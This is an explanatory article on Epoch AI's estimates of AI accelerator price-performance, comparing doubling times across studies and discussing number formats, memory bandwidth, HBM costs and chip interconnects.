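# Epoch AI's research on the price-performance of AI chips and trends in accelerator hardware

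## What chip price-performance is and why forecasters track it

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence, including the chips that companies use to train and run their models. It measures the price-performance of those chips, meaning a chip's speed divided by its price, to track how much more computation a dollar buys each year. This matters to AI developers because chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

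Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled data on hundreds of machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It is now funded by donations and commissioned work. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, says Epoch's partners include Google, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and hardware, energy and investment firms. He also says that Epoch takes no official position on AI policy.

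Most of Epoch AI's evidence on chips comes from four pieces of work. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the institute's founders, analyzed 470 graphics processors dating from 2006 to 2021. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 chips that researchers had commonly used in notable machine learning experiments. Epoch AI then opened a public database, which now covers more than 180 AI chips. In 2026 it published a study that weighted 24 chips by what buyers spent on them in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The sales figures in that study are estimates based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analyst coverage, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

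### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a model (fitting it to its data) consists mostly of these operations, so the number of FLOP is a natural measure of how much computation the training took. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that instruction as two FLOP, as manufacturers usually do on their specification sheets.

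FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s is a speed, the number of those operations performed per second. People often confuse the two, which differ as miles and miles per hour do. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) for a day performs about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

An accelerator is a chip that speeds up machine learning. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images on screens. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another kind of accelerator. Both do many simple calculations at the same time.

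An accelerator's speed depends on its number format, which is the way it stores numbers, and especially on how many bits it uses for each one. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and INT8 stores whole numbers in 8. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also allows smaller circuits and leaves less data to move. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. Many chips also have tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply matrices, or grids of numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. Tensor cores appeared in machine learning hardware in 2017 and usually use the formats with fewer bits.

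A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses and on which of its cores do the calculation. The documentation of Epoch AI's database uses Nvidia's A100, a data-center GPU from 2020, as its example. The A100 performs 19 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) in FP32, 78 trillion in ordinary FP16 and 310 trillion in FP16 on its tensor cores. At its release price of $15,000, it delivers 1.3 billion FLOP/s per dollar in FP32 and about 21 billion in FP16 on the tensor cores. For this chip at least, a price-performance figure given without a number format is uncertain by a factor of 16.

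All of these are peak speeds, the theoretical maximums on the specification sheet. Utilization is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models. Workloads fall short of the peak because arithmetic circuits sit idle while data arrives from memory, chips wait for results from other chips, and few workloads divide evenly across thousands of processors. Epoch AI considers utilization above 75 percent very unlikely even on a single GPU, where there are no network delays.

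### Speed, speed per dollar and computation per dollar

Three quantities go by names like "performance" in discussions of chips, and they grow at different rates or carry different units:

- speed per chip, in FLOP/s;
- speed per dollar, in FLOP/s per dollar, which is price-performance proper;
- computation per dollar, in FLOP per dollar, which is the total work a dollar's worth of chip does before its owner replaces it.

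Speed per chip can rise much faster than computation per dollar, because better chips also cost more. Nvidia's flagship AI chip sold for $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), a sixfold increase. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100. The H100 is therefore about a hundred times as fast, but a buyer with a fixed budget gets only seventeen times as much computation.

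To go from speed per dollar to computation per dollar one needs to know how long the chip works and how hard. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses this conversion:

FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s per dollar × service life in seconds × utilization

Epoch AI assigns the H100 a 2023 price of $30,000. The chip's peak FP16 speed on tensor cores is about 990 trillion FLOP/s, or 3.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar. Running at peak speed for two years (about 63 million seconds), it would yield about 2.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar, or about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> at 40 percent utilization. At that utilization, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would use up about $12 million worth of H100s.

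These inputs are all uncertain. Epoch's price for the H100 falls to $26,000 by 2025. The two-year service life is a convention, and it looks short for the largest models. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, though the median was closer to two years across all notable models. A chip that works for four years instead of two at the same utilization delivers twice as much computation per dollar, so the absolute level of price-performance could easily be off by a factor of two.

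Assumptions about service life and utilization affect the growth rate of price-performance less than its level. If both stay the same from one generation of chips to the next, they multiply every year's figure by the same constant, so computation per dollar grows exactly as fast as speed per dollar. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured speed per dollar, while Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive uses computation per dollar. Epoch AI acknowledged the mismatch but compared the two growth rates to give a rough sense of how they relate. The comparison is reasonable if service life and utilization stay constant. If utilization falls because memory or networks fail to keep up with processors, figures from specification sheets will overstate the progress.

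The conversion also leaves out a substantial part of the cost. The $30,000 covers the accelerator but not the rest of the server, the switches and cables that join chips into a cluster, the building, or the electricity. Electricity is probably the least serious of these omissions. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other loads in the building, for a total of about 1.4 kilowatts. At an illustrative ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running it nonstop for two years would cost about $2,400, or 8 percent of the chip's price. Cloud rental prices cover energy and maintenance, but they also include the vendor's profit, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound on training costs.

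### Growth rates and doubling times

Epoch usually reports a trend as a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at a constant rate of growth. If the quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year and doubles in *T* years, then (1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup> = 2, and so

*g* = 2<sup>1/*T*</sup> − 1

Some of its publications instead use orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. This rate equals 0.301 divided by *T*.

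| Doubling time | Growth per year | OOM per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 0.15 | 32-fold |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 0.12 | 16-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 0.10 | 10-fold |

Most of Epoch's estimates for price-performance lie in or near this range. Small differences in the doubling time compound, so a forecaster who assumes two years will expect about three times as much computation per dollar after a decade as one who assumes three years.

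### Why forecasters want the number

The forecaster's interest comes down to one identity:

computation bought = money spent × computation per dollar

The computation used to train a model is, by definition, the money spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Their growth factors multiply too, so growth in training computation can be split between budgets and hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 2026, puts the growth of computation in the training of frontier language models at 5 times per year since 2020, and the growth of training costs at 3.5 times per year. Dividing the first by the second gives growth in computation per dollar of about 1.4 times per year, a rough figure because it compares two separately fitted trends. Most of the growth in training computation has therefore come from developers spending more.

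Forecasters track chip price-performance, even though it has contributed less than spending to the growth in training computation, because spending can't keep growing at its recent rate. A budget that grows 3.5-fold every year grows more than 500-fold in five years, which would raise the cost of a training run from $100 million to over $50 billion. At some point companies will run out of money or willing investors, and budgets can then grow no faster than company revenues or the economy. Chips could keep improving after that. If budgets stopped growing and computation per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, a tenfold increase in training computation would take a little over eight years, compared with less than a year and a half at the recent pace. Anyone who thinks that AI capabilities depend heavily on computation therefore has to estimate when spending growth will slow and how fast chips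 will be improving when it does.

In its 2022 founding announcement, Epoch AI said it would measure trends and build quantitative forecasts, using the trends to help choose the forecasts' parameters. Computation per dollar is one such parameter. It also affects which companies or governments can afford a training run. It does not measure what a system can do, however. Epoch AI cautions that doubling the computation budget has not always brought the same improvement in capability, and that the relationship varies widely between fields.

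### Moore's law and Huang's law

Epoch compares its results with two rules of thumb from the chip industry. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to the Computer History Museum's article *1965*, Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he first projected a doubling every year, based on a line through five data points, and he changed the forecast to every two years in 1975. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that the speed of GPUs increases 25-fold every five years, or doubles about every 1.1 years.

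Neither Moore's law nor Huang's law takes price into account. Moore's law is about transistors, so Epoch AI has to assume that FLOP/s grow in step with them to make the comparison, and it offers both laws only as a rough guide. Huang's law also includes gains from simpler number formats. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, on Nvidia's blog, reported how the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, accounts for a thousandfold gain over a decade in the speed at which a single GPU runs trained AI models. He attributes a factor of just 2.5 to smaller transistors and a factor of 16, the largest share, to simpler number formats. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's main figures exclude gains from simpler formats because they keep the format fixed at 32 bits, which explains some of the difference between their growth rate and Huang's.

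## How fast performance per dollar has grown

Before 2022, published estimates of the time price-performance takes to grow tenfold ranged from about five to about fifteen years. The shortest estimate for GPUs came from the Median Group, a research organization that in 2018 put the doubling time at 1.5 years in FP32. Bergal's 2019 analysis found a doubling time of 4.4 years for the same format, but 1.8 years for FP16 when the chip fused each multiplication with an addition. Studies of ordinary processors, starting with economist William Nordhaus's in 2001, found doubling times of 1.6 to 2.3 years, but they mostly counted instructions per second rather than floating-point operations.

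Epoch AI had little confidence in these figures. It had found errors in the Median Group's estimate, which the group later corrected, and it noted that Bergal's 1.8 years came from only nine chips. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu sought a better estimate from a larger sample.

### The 2022 study of 470 GPUs

Epoch's researchers merged the Median Group's dataset of 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs with a dataset of 413 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel that Sun and colleagues had compiled in 2019. They removed duplicates, near-identical versions of the same product, and all GPUs from before 2006. Data sheets for most of those older cards list no FLOP/s figure, so it was unclear where the numbers in the dataset had come from, and the cards predate the features that let programmers use GPUs for general calculation. For 20 GPUs, the recorded FP16 speed was about a sixtieth of the FP32 speed, so the researchers suspected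 errors and dropped those FP16 values.

That left 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a regression line to these GPUs' FP32 FLOP/s per dollar to get the main doubling time, then did the same for three smaller groups. The annual rates below are calculated from their doubling times.

| Chips | Number format | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
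| All 470 GPUs | FP32 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 | 33% |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 | 40% |
| 57 GPUs with the best price-performance in their month | FP32 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 | 26% |
| 91 GPUs with FP16 data | FP16 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 | 35% |

The 26 machine learning GPUs came from papers describing 75 milestone models. Their price-performance grew fastest, doubling every 2.07 years, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred an estimate of about 2.5 years because the difference from the full sample was not statistically significant and could have another explanation. The older machine learning GPUs had middling price-performance for their time, while the newest were among the best available. Laboratories may have started choosing chips with better price-performance, which would explain part of the faster growth.

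This is a fair reason to discount the figure as a measure of how fast hardware improves. The 2.07-year figure may still be better for measuring what laboratories got for their money, but the extra gain from choosing better chips ends once everyone is buying the best ones. Epoch AI's 2023 study of machine learning chips found a similar figure of 2.1 years.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu called any doubling time below two years or above three implausible given their data. That range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the narrow interval for all 470 GPUs, which reflects scatter around the trend line but not uncertainty from the choice of chips. Missing prices seem to matter less than that choice. They had speeds for 1,848 GPUs, most without prices, and the trend in speed was almost the same as for the 470.

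Changes in chip prices had little effect on the result. Speed per chip in the 470-GPU sample doubled every 2.31 years, only slightly faster than speed per dollar, which implies that the typical price rose by about 2 percent a year. By contrast, the price of Nvidia's flagship data-center chip rose sixfold between 2016 and 2022. A sample that includes desktop graphics cards may therefore poorly represent the hardware that AI companies buy.

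### The 2024 estimate for leading data-center GPUs

Epoch AI's next estimate covered that hardware directly. In *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, Rahman (2024) reported growth of around 30% per year, which doubles performance per dollar about every 2.6 years. Epoch AI priced each GPU at one-eighth of the full cost of a DGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU server, at the time of the GPU's release, so the price includes a share of the server and of the hardware that connects the chips. It then used a producer price index for the data industry to convert every price to October 2022 dollars, choosing the month the H100 came out.

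The result is well within the 2022 range, despite the different chips and prices. But "30 percent a year" is easy to misread. If performance per dollar rises by 30 percent, the cost of a given amount of performance falls by 23 percent. If the cost falls by 30 percent, performance per dollar rises by 43 percent. After ten years, these two rates give levels of performance per dollar that differ by a factor of 2.6. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the economics of storing AI-generated content, uses the second kind of rate. In its fit to Epoch AI's hardware data, the price of a unit of FP16 tensor-core speed falls by 30 percent a year.

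Epoch AI publishes two growth rates for performance per dollar. As of November 2026, its dashboard gives 49 percent a year since 2023, a doubling time of 1.7 years. This rate comes from the 2026 study of chip sales. An overview of AI chips, updated the same month, gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s and describes Nvidia's latest generation as continuing that pattern.

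### What buyers got for their money, 2023 to 2025

The earlier estimates counted each chip once, however many units it sold. For the 2026 study, Epoch AI instead estimated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter. It covered 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP<sub>*i*</sub> × units<sub>*i*</sub>) ÷ Σ (price<sub>*i*</sub> × units<sub>*i*</sub>)

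where units<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of chips of type *i* sold in the quarter. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 2,000 trillion in an 8-bit format has the same TPP in both, 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second. The measure is meant to stop a chip from looking better merely because its maker quotes the speed in a smaller format.

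In constant 2025 dollars, the average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> in the last quarter of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to all 12 quarters grows by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45 percent.

The growth was far from steady. It ran at about 6 percent a year until mid-2024. Then buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100 and H200, and the average roughly doubled within a year. Epoch's quarterly figures for spending and performance show how closely the average followed that switch:

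| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

The growth rate of a series with this shape depends on how it is calculated. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year, or a doubling time of 2.1 years. The fitted rate is higher because the trend line starts at about 0.71 in early 2023, well below the actual 0.92. Epoch calculates its interval by refitting the trend to random resamples of the data. Because the data contain only one complete change of generation, resampling can't show whether the next one will be as large or take as long.

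A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the higher rate. Nvidia's GB300, the later and faster of the two Blackwell products in the study, costs about 5.5 times the P100's 2016 launch price after inflation but has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which again works out to growth of about 49 percent a year over nine years.

Both calculations depend on which number format one uses to measure the GB300's speed, however. TPP is the same in every format only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, which it doesn't on this chip. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, at 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion in 4-bit numbers. That is 118 times the P100's TPP in the 8-bit format and 184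 times in the 4-bit format, so Epoch seems to have used the 4-bit speed to get its factor of about 200.

Calculated with its 8-bit speed, the GB300's performance per dollar would be about a third lower. Growth between the first and last quarters of the sales series would drop from 40 to about 30 percent a year, and growth since the P100 would drop from 49 to about 41 percent a year. Only companies that can run their models in 4-bit numbers get the larger gains.

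### List price and procurement cost

Epoch AI's price for a chip is what the main owner of the computing power pays for it. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei mostly sell to outside customers, so their prices include the designer's profit. Google and Amazon designed their chips largely for their own data centers. For these chips, Epoch AI uses the procurement cost, which covers production and the margin of partners such as Broadcom but no profit for Google or Amazon. Leaving out that profit raises the chips' measured performance per dollar, and an outside customer could not have bought a TPU at the price in the data. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.88 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.33 times for Nvidia's GB300, and part of that gap comes from Nvidia's margin.

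The mixed prices distort comparisons between chips much more than they distort the trend. Performance per dollar grew by about 46 percent a year between the first and last quarters among the Nvidia products for which Epoch gives separate figures in those quarters (the A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300). The rate for all chips was 40 percent, so cheap in-house hardware did not produce the growth.

The way Epoch AI records TPU costs could later create a false slowdown in performance per dollar. Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation states that future TPU costs will reflect the average price that all customers pay. The recorded price-performance of TPUs could then fall without any change in the chips.

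Another weakness is that only the H100/H200 line has a price that changes from year to year. Every other chip has a single representative price, so the data omit later discounts. The prices also exclude the rest of the server, which the 2024 estimate included.

### Whether 1.7 years refutes the 2022 range

A doubling time of 1.7 years lies outside the range that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought plausible, but it does not refute them. Their range described the 15 years up to 2021, while the newer estimate covers only three later years. The newer estimate's interval, 1.4 to 2.3 years, also overlaps with their range.

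The two studies also weight chips differently. An average weighted by spending can rise whenever buyers switch to better chips, even if those chips were already on sale. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu discounted their own 2.07-year figure because of a similar effect.

The units make the most difference. The 2022 study measured FP32 performance on a GPU's ordinary cores, which Nvidia no longer puts much effort into improving. According to Epoch AI, the H200 reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and the Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300, reaches 80 trillion, about a fifth more. The price rose by at least as much. The Blackwell Ultra's is 5.5 times the P100's $5,700, or over $31,000 even before adjusting for inflation, compared with $26,000 for the H100/H200 line in 2025. By the 2022 study's measure, the chips behind the 2025 jump therefore brought no improvement in performance per dollar.

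The 2022 rate described the hardware it covered reasonably well, but it would have been a bad forecast for the chips AI companies were about to buy. Measuring these chips by FP32 performance alone would now miss nearly all of the progress that matters to those companies.

### Nvidia's data-center GPUs on their own

Del Sozzo, Fleming and their colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies computing progress, think Epoch AI's estimates of chip progress are too low. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Speed per chip doubled every 1.43 years in FP16 and every 1.67 years in FP32. Prices rose about 15 percent a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly, by 41 percent a year in FP16 (doubling about every 2.0 years) and 31 percent a year in FP32 (doubling about every 2.5 years).

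The per-dollar figures cover only 68 of the GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out a third of the sample because Nvidia usually doesn't announce retail prices for its top data-center products and large customers negotiate their own deals. Prices are in release-year dollars, and adjusting them for inflation would raise the growth rates a little.

Del Sozzo and colleagues first criticize Huang's law. In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the theoretical speed when at least half of the numbers, in a fixed pattern, are zero. The comparison uses five chips and implies growth of 138 percent a year. The researchers object that this rate is no guide to the future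 because number formats cannot keep shrinking. This is hard to dispute, since a format that has gone from 16 bits to 4 has very little room left to shrink.

Their own FP16 series has a milder form of the same problem. Nvidia's data-center GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the study uses FP32 speeds for those years. The authors argue that programmers who wanted 16-bit arithmetic on the older chips had to emulate it at FP32 speed. That is a sensible way to measure what users could get, but part of the 41 percent still comes from a one-time move from 32 bits to 16. The FP32 series has a similar break in 2020, when it switches to a tensor-core format called TF32, which uses 19 bits despite its name.

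There are two objections to Epoch AI's method. Its database of about 170 devices gives rarely used chips as much weight as the ones that dominate AI. It also puts ordinary cores and tensor cores in separate trends, although the two compete for space on the same chip and Nvidia has been trading one for the other. Both objections have merit for speed per chip, where Del Sozzo and colleagues find FP16 growth of 62 percent a year and Epoch AI finds 36 percent.

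These criticisms matter less for speed per dollar. In FP32, the MIT growth rate is 31 percent and Epoch's is 30 percent. The chips that improved fastest also rose fastest in price, so dividing by price removes most of the difference. The complaint about rarely used chips doesn't apply very well to the 2024 estimate, because its prices came from Nvidia's own DGX servers.

In FP16 the estimates still differ substantially, at 41 percent against 30, and tensor cores probably explain much of the gap. *To Store or To Regenerate?* supports this explanation. It uses tensor-core speeds from Epoch's own database and finds that performance per dollar grows by 43 percent a year, close to the MIT figure of 41 percent. 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is much closer to how people actually train and run AI models than FP32 on ordinary cores, so a rate of about 40 percent better describes the past decade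 or two of AI hardware. However, that rate includes the one-time gain from introducing tensor cores, and forecasters should not assume another gain of the same size.

The table sets the main estimates side by side. Each growth rate is for performance per dollar.

| Estimate | Chips | Price | Number format | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | Single chip or card | FP32 | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
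| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-center GPUs | One-eighth of a server, adjusted for inflation | FP16 and FP32 | Up to 2024 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Sale price, or procurement cost for Google and Amazon, adjusted for inflation | TPP | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs | Release price, not adjusted for inflation | FP16 (FP32 before 2016) | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
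| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs | Release price, not adjusted for inflation | FP32 (TF32 on tensor cores from 2020) | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |

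## Number formats, memory and interconnect

The share of a chip's arithmetic speed that a user gets depends on the number format, how fast the chip reads its memory, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Epoch AI first measured all three together in its 2023 study.

### The 2023 study

Epoch AI compared its 47 machine learning accelerators, which date from 2010 to 2023, with 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 that mostly had other uses. These are its trends for the 47 accelerators, with annual rates calculated from the doubling times:

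| Quantity | Chips with data | Doubling time | 90% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed | 45 | 2.3 years | 2.1 to 2.6 | 35% |
| FP32 computation per dollar | 33 | 2.1 years | 1.6 to 2.9 | 39% |
| FP32 speed per watt | 43 | 3.0 years | 2.7 to 3.3 | 26% |
| Memory capacity | 47 | 4 years | 3 to 6 | 19% |
| Memory bandwidth | 47 | 4 years | 3 to 5 | 19% |

The general GPUs gained FP32 speed at almost the same rate. Machine learning chips were faster at any given date, but their lead did not grow. FP32 speed grew faster than the number of transistors, which doubled every 2.9 years, and clock speeds hardly changed, so some of the gain must have come from designs that do more arithmetic per transistor.

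To calculate computation per dollar, Epoch AI adjusted each chip's release price for inflation and spread it over two years, so a $30,000 chip costs about $1.71 an hour. For TPUs and some other chips with no clear release price, it used Google Cloud's rental price on July 3, 2023, minus an assumed profit margin of 40 percent. A rental price of $2.85 an hour would also give a cost of $1.71.

The rental method is the weaker of the two. If Google's real margin were 60 percent, the hourly cost would be $1.14 and the chip's price-performance would be 50 percent higher. Rents also tend to fall when better chips arrive, so using 2023 rents for older chips may flatten the trend by making an old TPU look cheaper than it was when new.

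Machine learning chips delivered less FP32 computation per dollar than other GPUs. AI developers chose them for fast arithmetic in shorter number formats, more memory and better connections between chips, which FP32 speed doesn't measure.

### The hardware database

After the study, Epoch AI launched a public database with more than 100 accelerators. It includes every GPU or TPU used to train a model listed in Epoch AI's database of notable AI models. It also includes chips that major cloud companies rent out for machine learning, and chips clearly designed for machine learning, judging by their description, number formats or product family. It excludes CPUs.

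This rule is broader than the 2023 study's. The database can include chips with no documented use in training a notable model, so trends across the whole database describe what manufacturers offer more than what laboratories use.

Specifications come from the manufacturers' data sheets, and release prices come from sources such as news coverage and hardware price archives. Many columns are empty. The gaps matter most for price-performance, which can't be calculated for a chip without a price. The 2023 study's price-performance trend omits 14 of the 47 accelerators.

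When it launched the database, Epoch AI reported that raw operations per second had grown by about 20 percent a year, well below the 35 percent in the 2023 study. It attributed further gains to tensor cores and shorter number formats.

### How far shorter number formats can go

The 2023 study compared each chip's speed in shorter formats with its own FP32 speed:

| Format, on tensor cores | Average speedup over FP32 | Speedup on the H100 |
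|---|---|---|
| TF32 (19 bits) | 5× | 7× |
| FP16 | 8× | 15× |
| INT8 | 13× | 30× |

At the FP32 growth rate, an eightfold gain would take about seven years. The averages are rough because Epoch AI had data on only seven to ten chips for each of these formats. It left out GPUs that were no faster in the shorter format, so the averages apply only to chips with dedicated hardware.

Going from FP32 to TF32 makes the H100 seven times as fast while removing less than half of the bits. Most of that gain comes from switching to tensor cores. Going from TF32 to FP16 and from FP16 to INT8 each roughly doubles the speed. Future gains from shorter formats should be closer to these doublings than to the sevenfold gain.

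Few of those doublings remain. Nvidia's newest chips already work in 4-bit numbers, which leaves two halvings, worth a factor of about four by the usual rule of thumb. FP32 progress at the 2023 rate would deliver the same factor in 4.6 years. Even a factor of four may be optimistic, because a model also has to stay accurate with coarser numbers. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Training often uses longer formats for this reason, so more halvings are left in principle, but they are harder to use.

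The choice of format can also reverse a ranking of chips. In FP32, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, delivered the most computation per dollar in the 2023 study. In INT4, a 4-bit format, Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon. Developers use INT4 mainly to run trained models, so the RTX 4090's advantage in that format is weak evidence about which card is cheaper for training.

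### The memory wall

An accelerator keeps a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) in its main memory and must copy them through smaller, faster memories to its arithmetic circuits before it can calculate with them. Arithmetic speed has grown faster than the speed of this copying, a problem known as the "memory wall".

The H100 reads up to 3.3 terabytes per second from its main memory. Dividing its peak FP16 speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s by that bandwidth gives 300 operations per byte. A program that performs fewer operations on each byte it reads will leave some of the arithmetic circuits idle.

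Generating text for one user involves far fewer than 300 operations per byte. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads every weight in use, multiplies it by a number and adds the result to a running total. Each weight therefore needs two operations and takes up two bytes in FP16, which works out to one operation per byte. At that rate, an H100 serving a single user would use about a three-hundredth of its peak speed. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives a similar figure of one or two operations per byte.

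Companies serve many users together so that the chip can read each weight once and use it for everyone's next token. With 300 simultaneous users, this could in principle keep an H100 fully busy. But the chip also stores a cache of intermediate results for each user's text, which it has to reread for every new token. Users can share this work only if their texts begin the same way.

These caches have to fit in memory alongside the weights. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, therefore treats capacity as a separate limit, the "memory capacity wall", and argues that the standard comparison of a chip's arithmetic speed with its bandwidth misses it.

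Memory bandwidth limits training much less than inference, because training processes huge batches of text at once and uses each weight many times. Peak FLOP/s is therefore a better guide to the cost of training a model than to the cost of running one.

At the rates in the 2023 study, the number of operations per byte that a chip needs to stay busy doubles every

1 ÷ (1/2.3 − 1/4) ≈ 5.4 years.

This comparison uses FP32 speeds, and the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth has grown faster in shorter formats. Wing VC estimates that low-precision speed grew at least 56-fold from the A100 to Nvidia's Rubin generation while bandwidth grew 11-fold, so operations per byte rose fivefold. That ratio overstates the problem if the later chip uses a shorter format, because halving the number of bits also halves the data the chip must read for each weight. A model limited by bandwidth can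 then generate text twice as fast even if the arithmetic circuits get no faster.

The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth has not grown with every generation. Nvidia lists a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second for the Blackwell Ultra, about 2.4 times the H100's, and 8-bit computing speed rose by roughly the same factor between the two chips.

### More memory, at a higher cost

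Chipmakers have kept up partly by buying more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, compared with 141 gigabytes in the H200 and 80 in the most common H100.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers components for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Total spending on these components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. HBM's share of quarterly component spending grew from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

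Memory accounts for two-thirds of component costs, so halving the cost of the processor itself would reduce the total by less than a sixth. Memory prices may therefore increasingly determine how fast price-performance improves, although the price buyers pay also includes the designer's profit margin. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027.

FLOP/s per dollar includes the cost of memory but not its benefits. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and 76 percent more memory, so at the same price the two have identical price-performance by any FLOP/s measure. But a company that runs large models for many users would much prefer the H200.

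The total memory bandwidth that the industry ships grows far faster than the bandwidth of each chip. Epoch AI estimated the total by multiplying quarterly shipments of each chip by its memory bandwidth. This total grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, compared with 1.19 for a single chip in the 2023 study. Most of the increase came from selling more chips, which allows many more users to be served at once but does not ease the memory wall within each chip.

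The estimate of the total is uncertain partly because Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI had to model the switch between them from six public clues, such as news reports on production and a sales figure from Jensen Huang. The data also count chips shipped, some of which may sit unused, and leave out smaller manufacturers such as Groq and Cerebras.

### Connections between chips

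Large models need more memory and computing power than one accelerator has, so developers split them across many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results. Google, for example, trained its PaLM language model on 6,144 chips.

The bandwidth of PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a computer's processor and its accelerators, doubled twice in 12 years, from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. This was even slower than the growth in memory. Nvidia and Google built faster connections of their own. Nvidia's NVLink gives each H100 chip 900 gigabytes per second, seven times as much as PCIe. Epoch AI did not fit a growth rate to interconnect bandwidth. A single rate would have been hard to interpret because the largest improvement came from changing to a different kind of connection.

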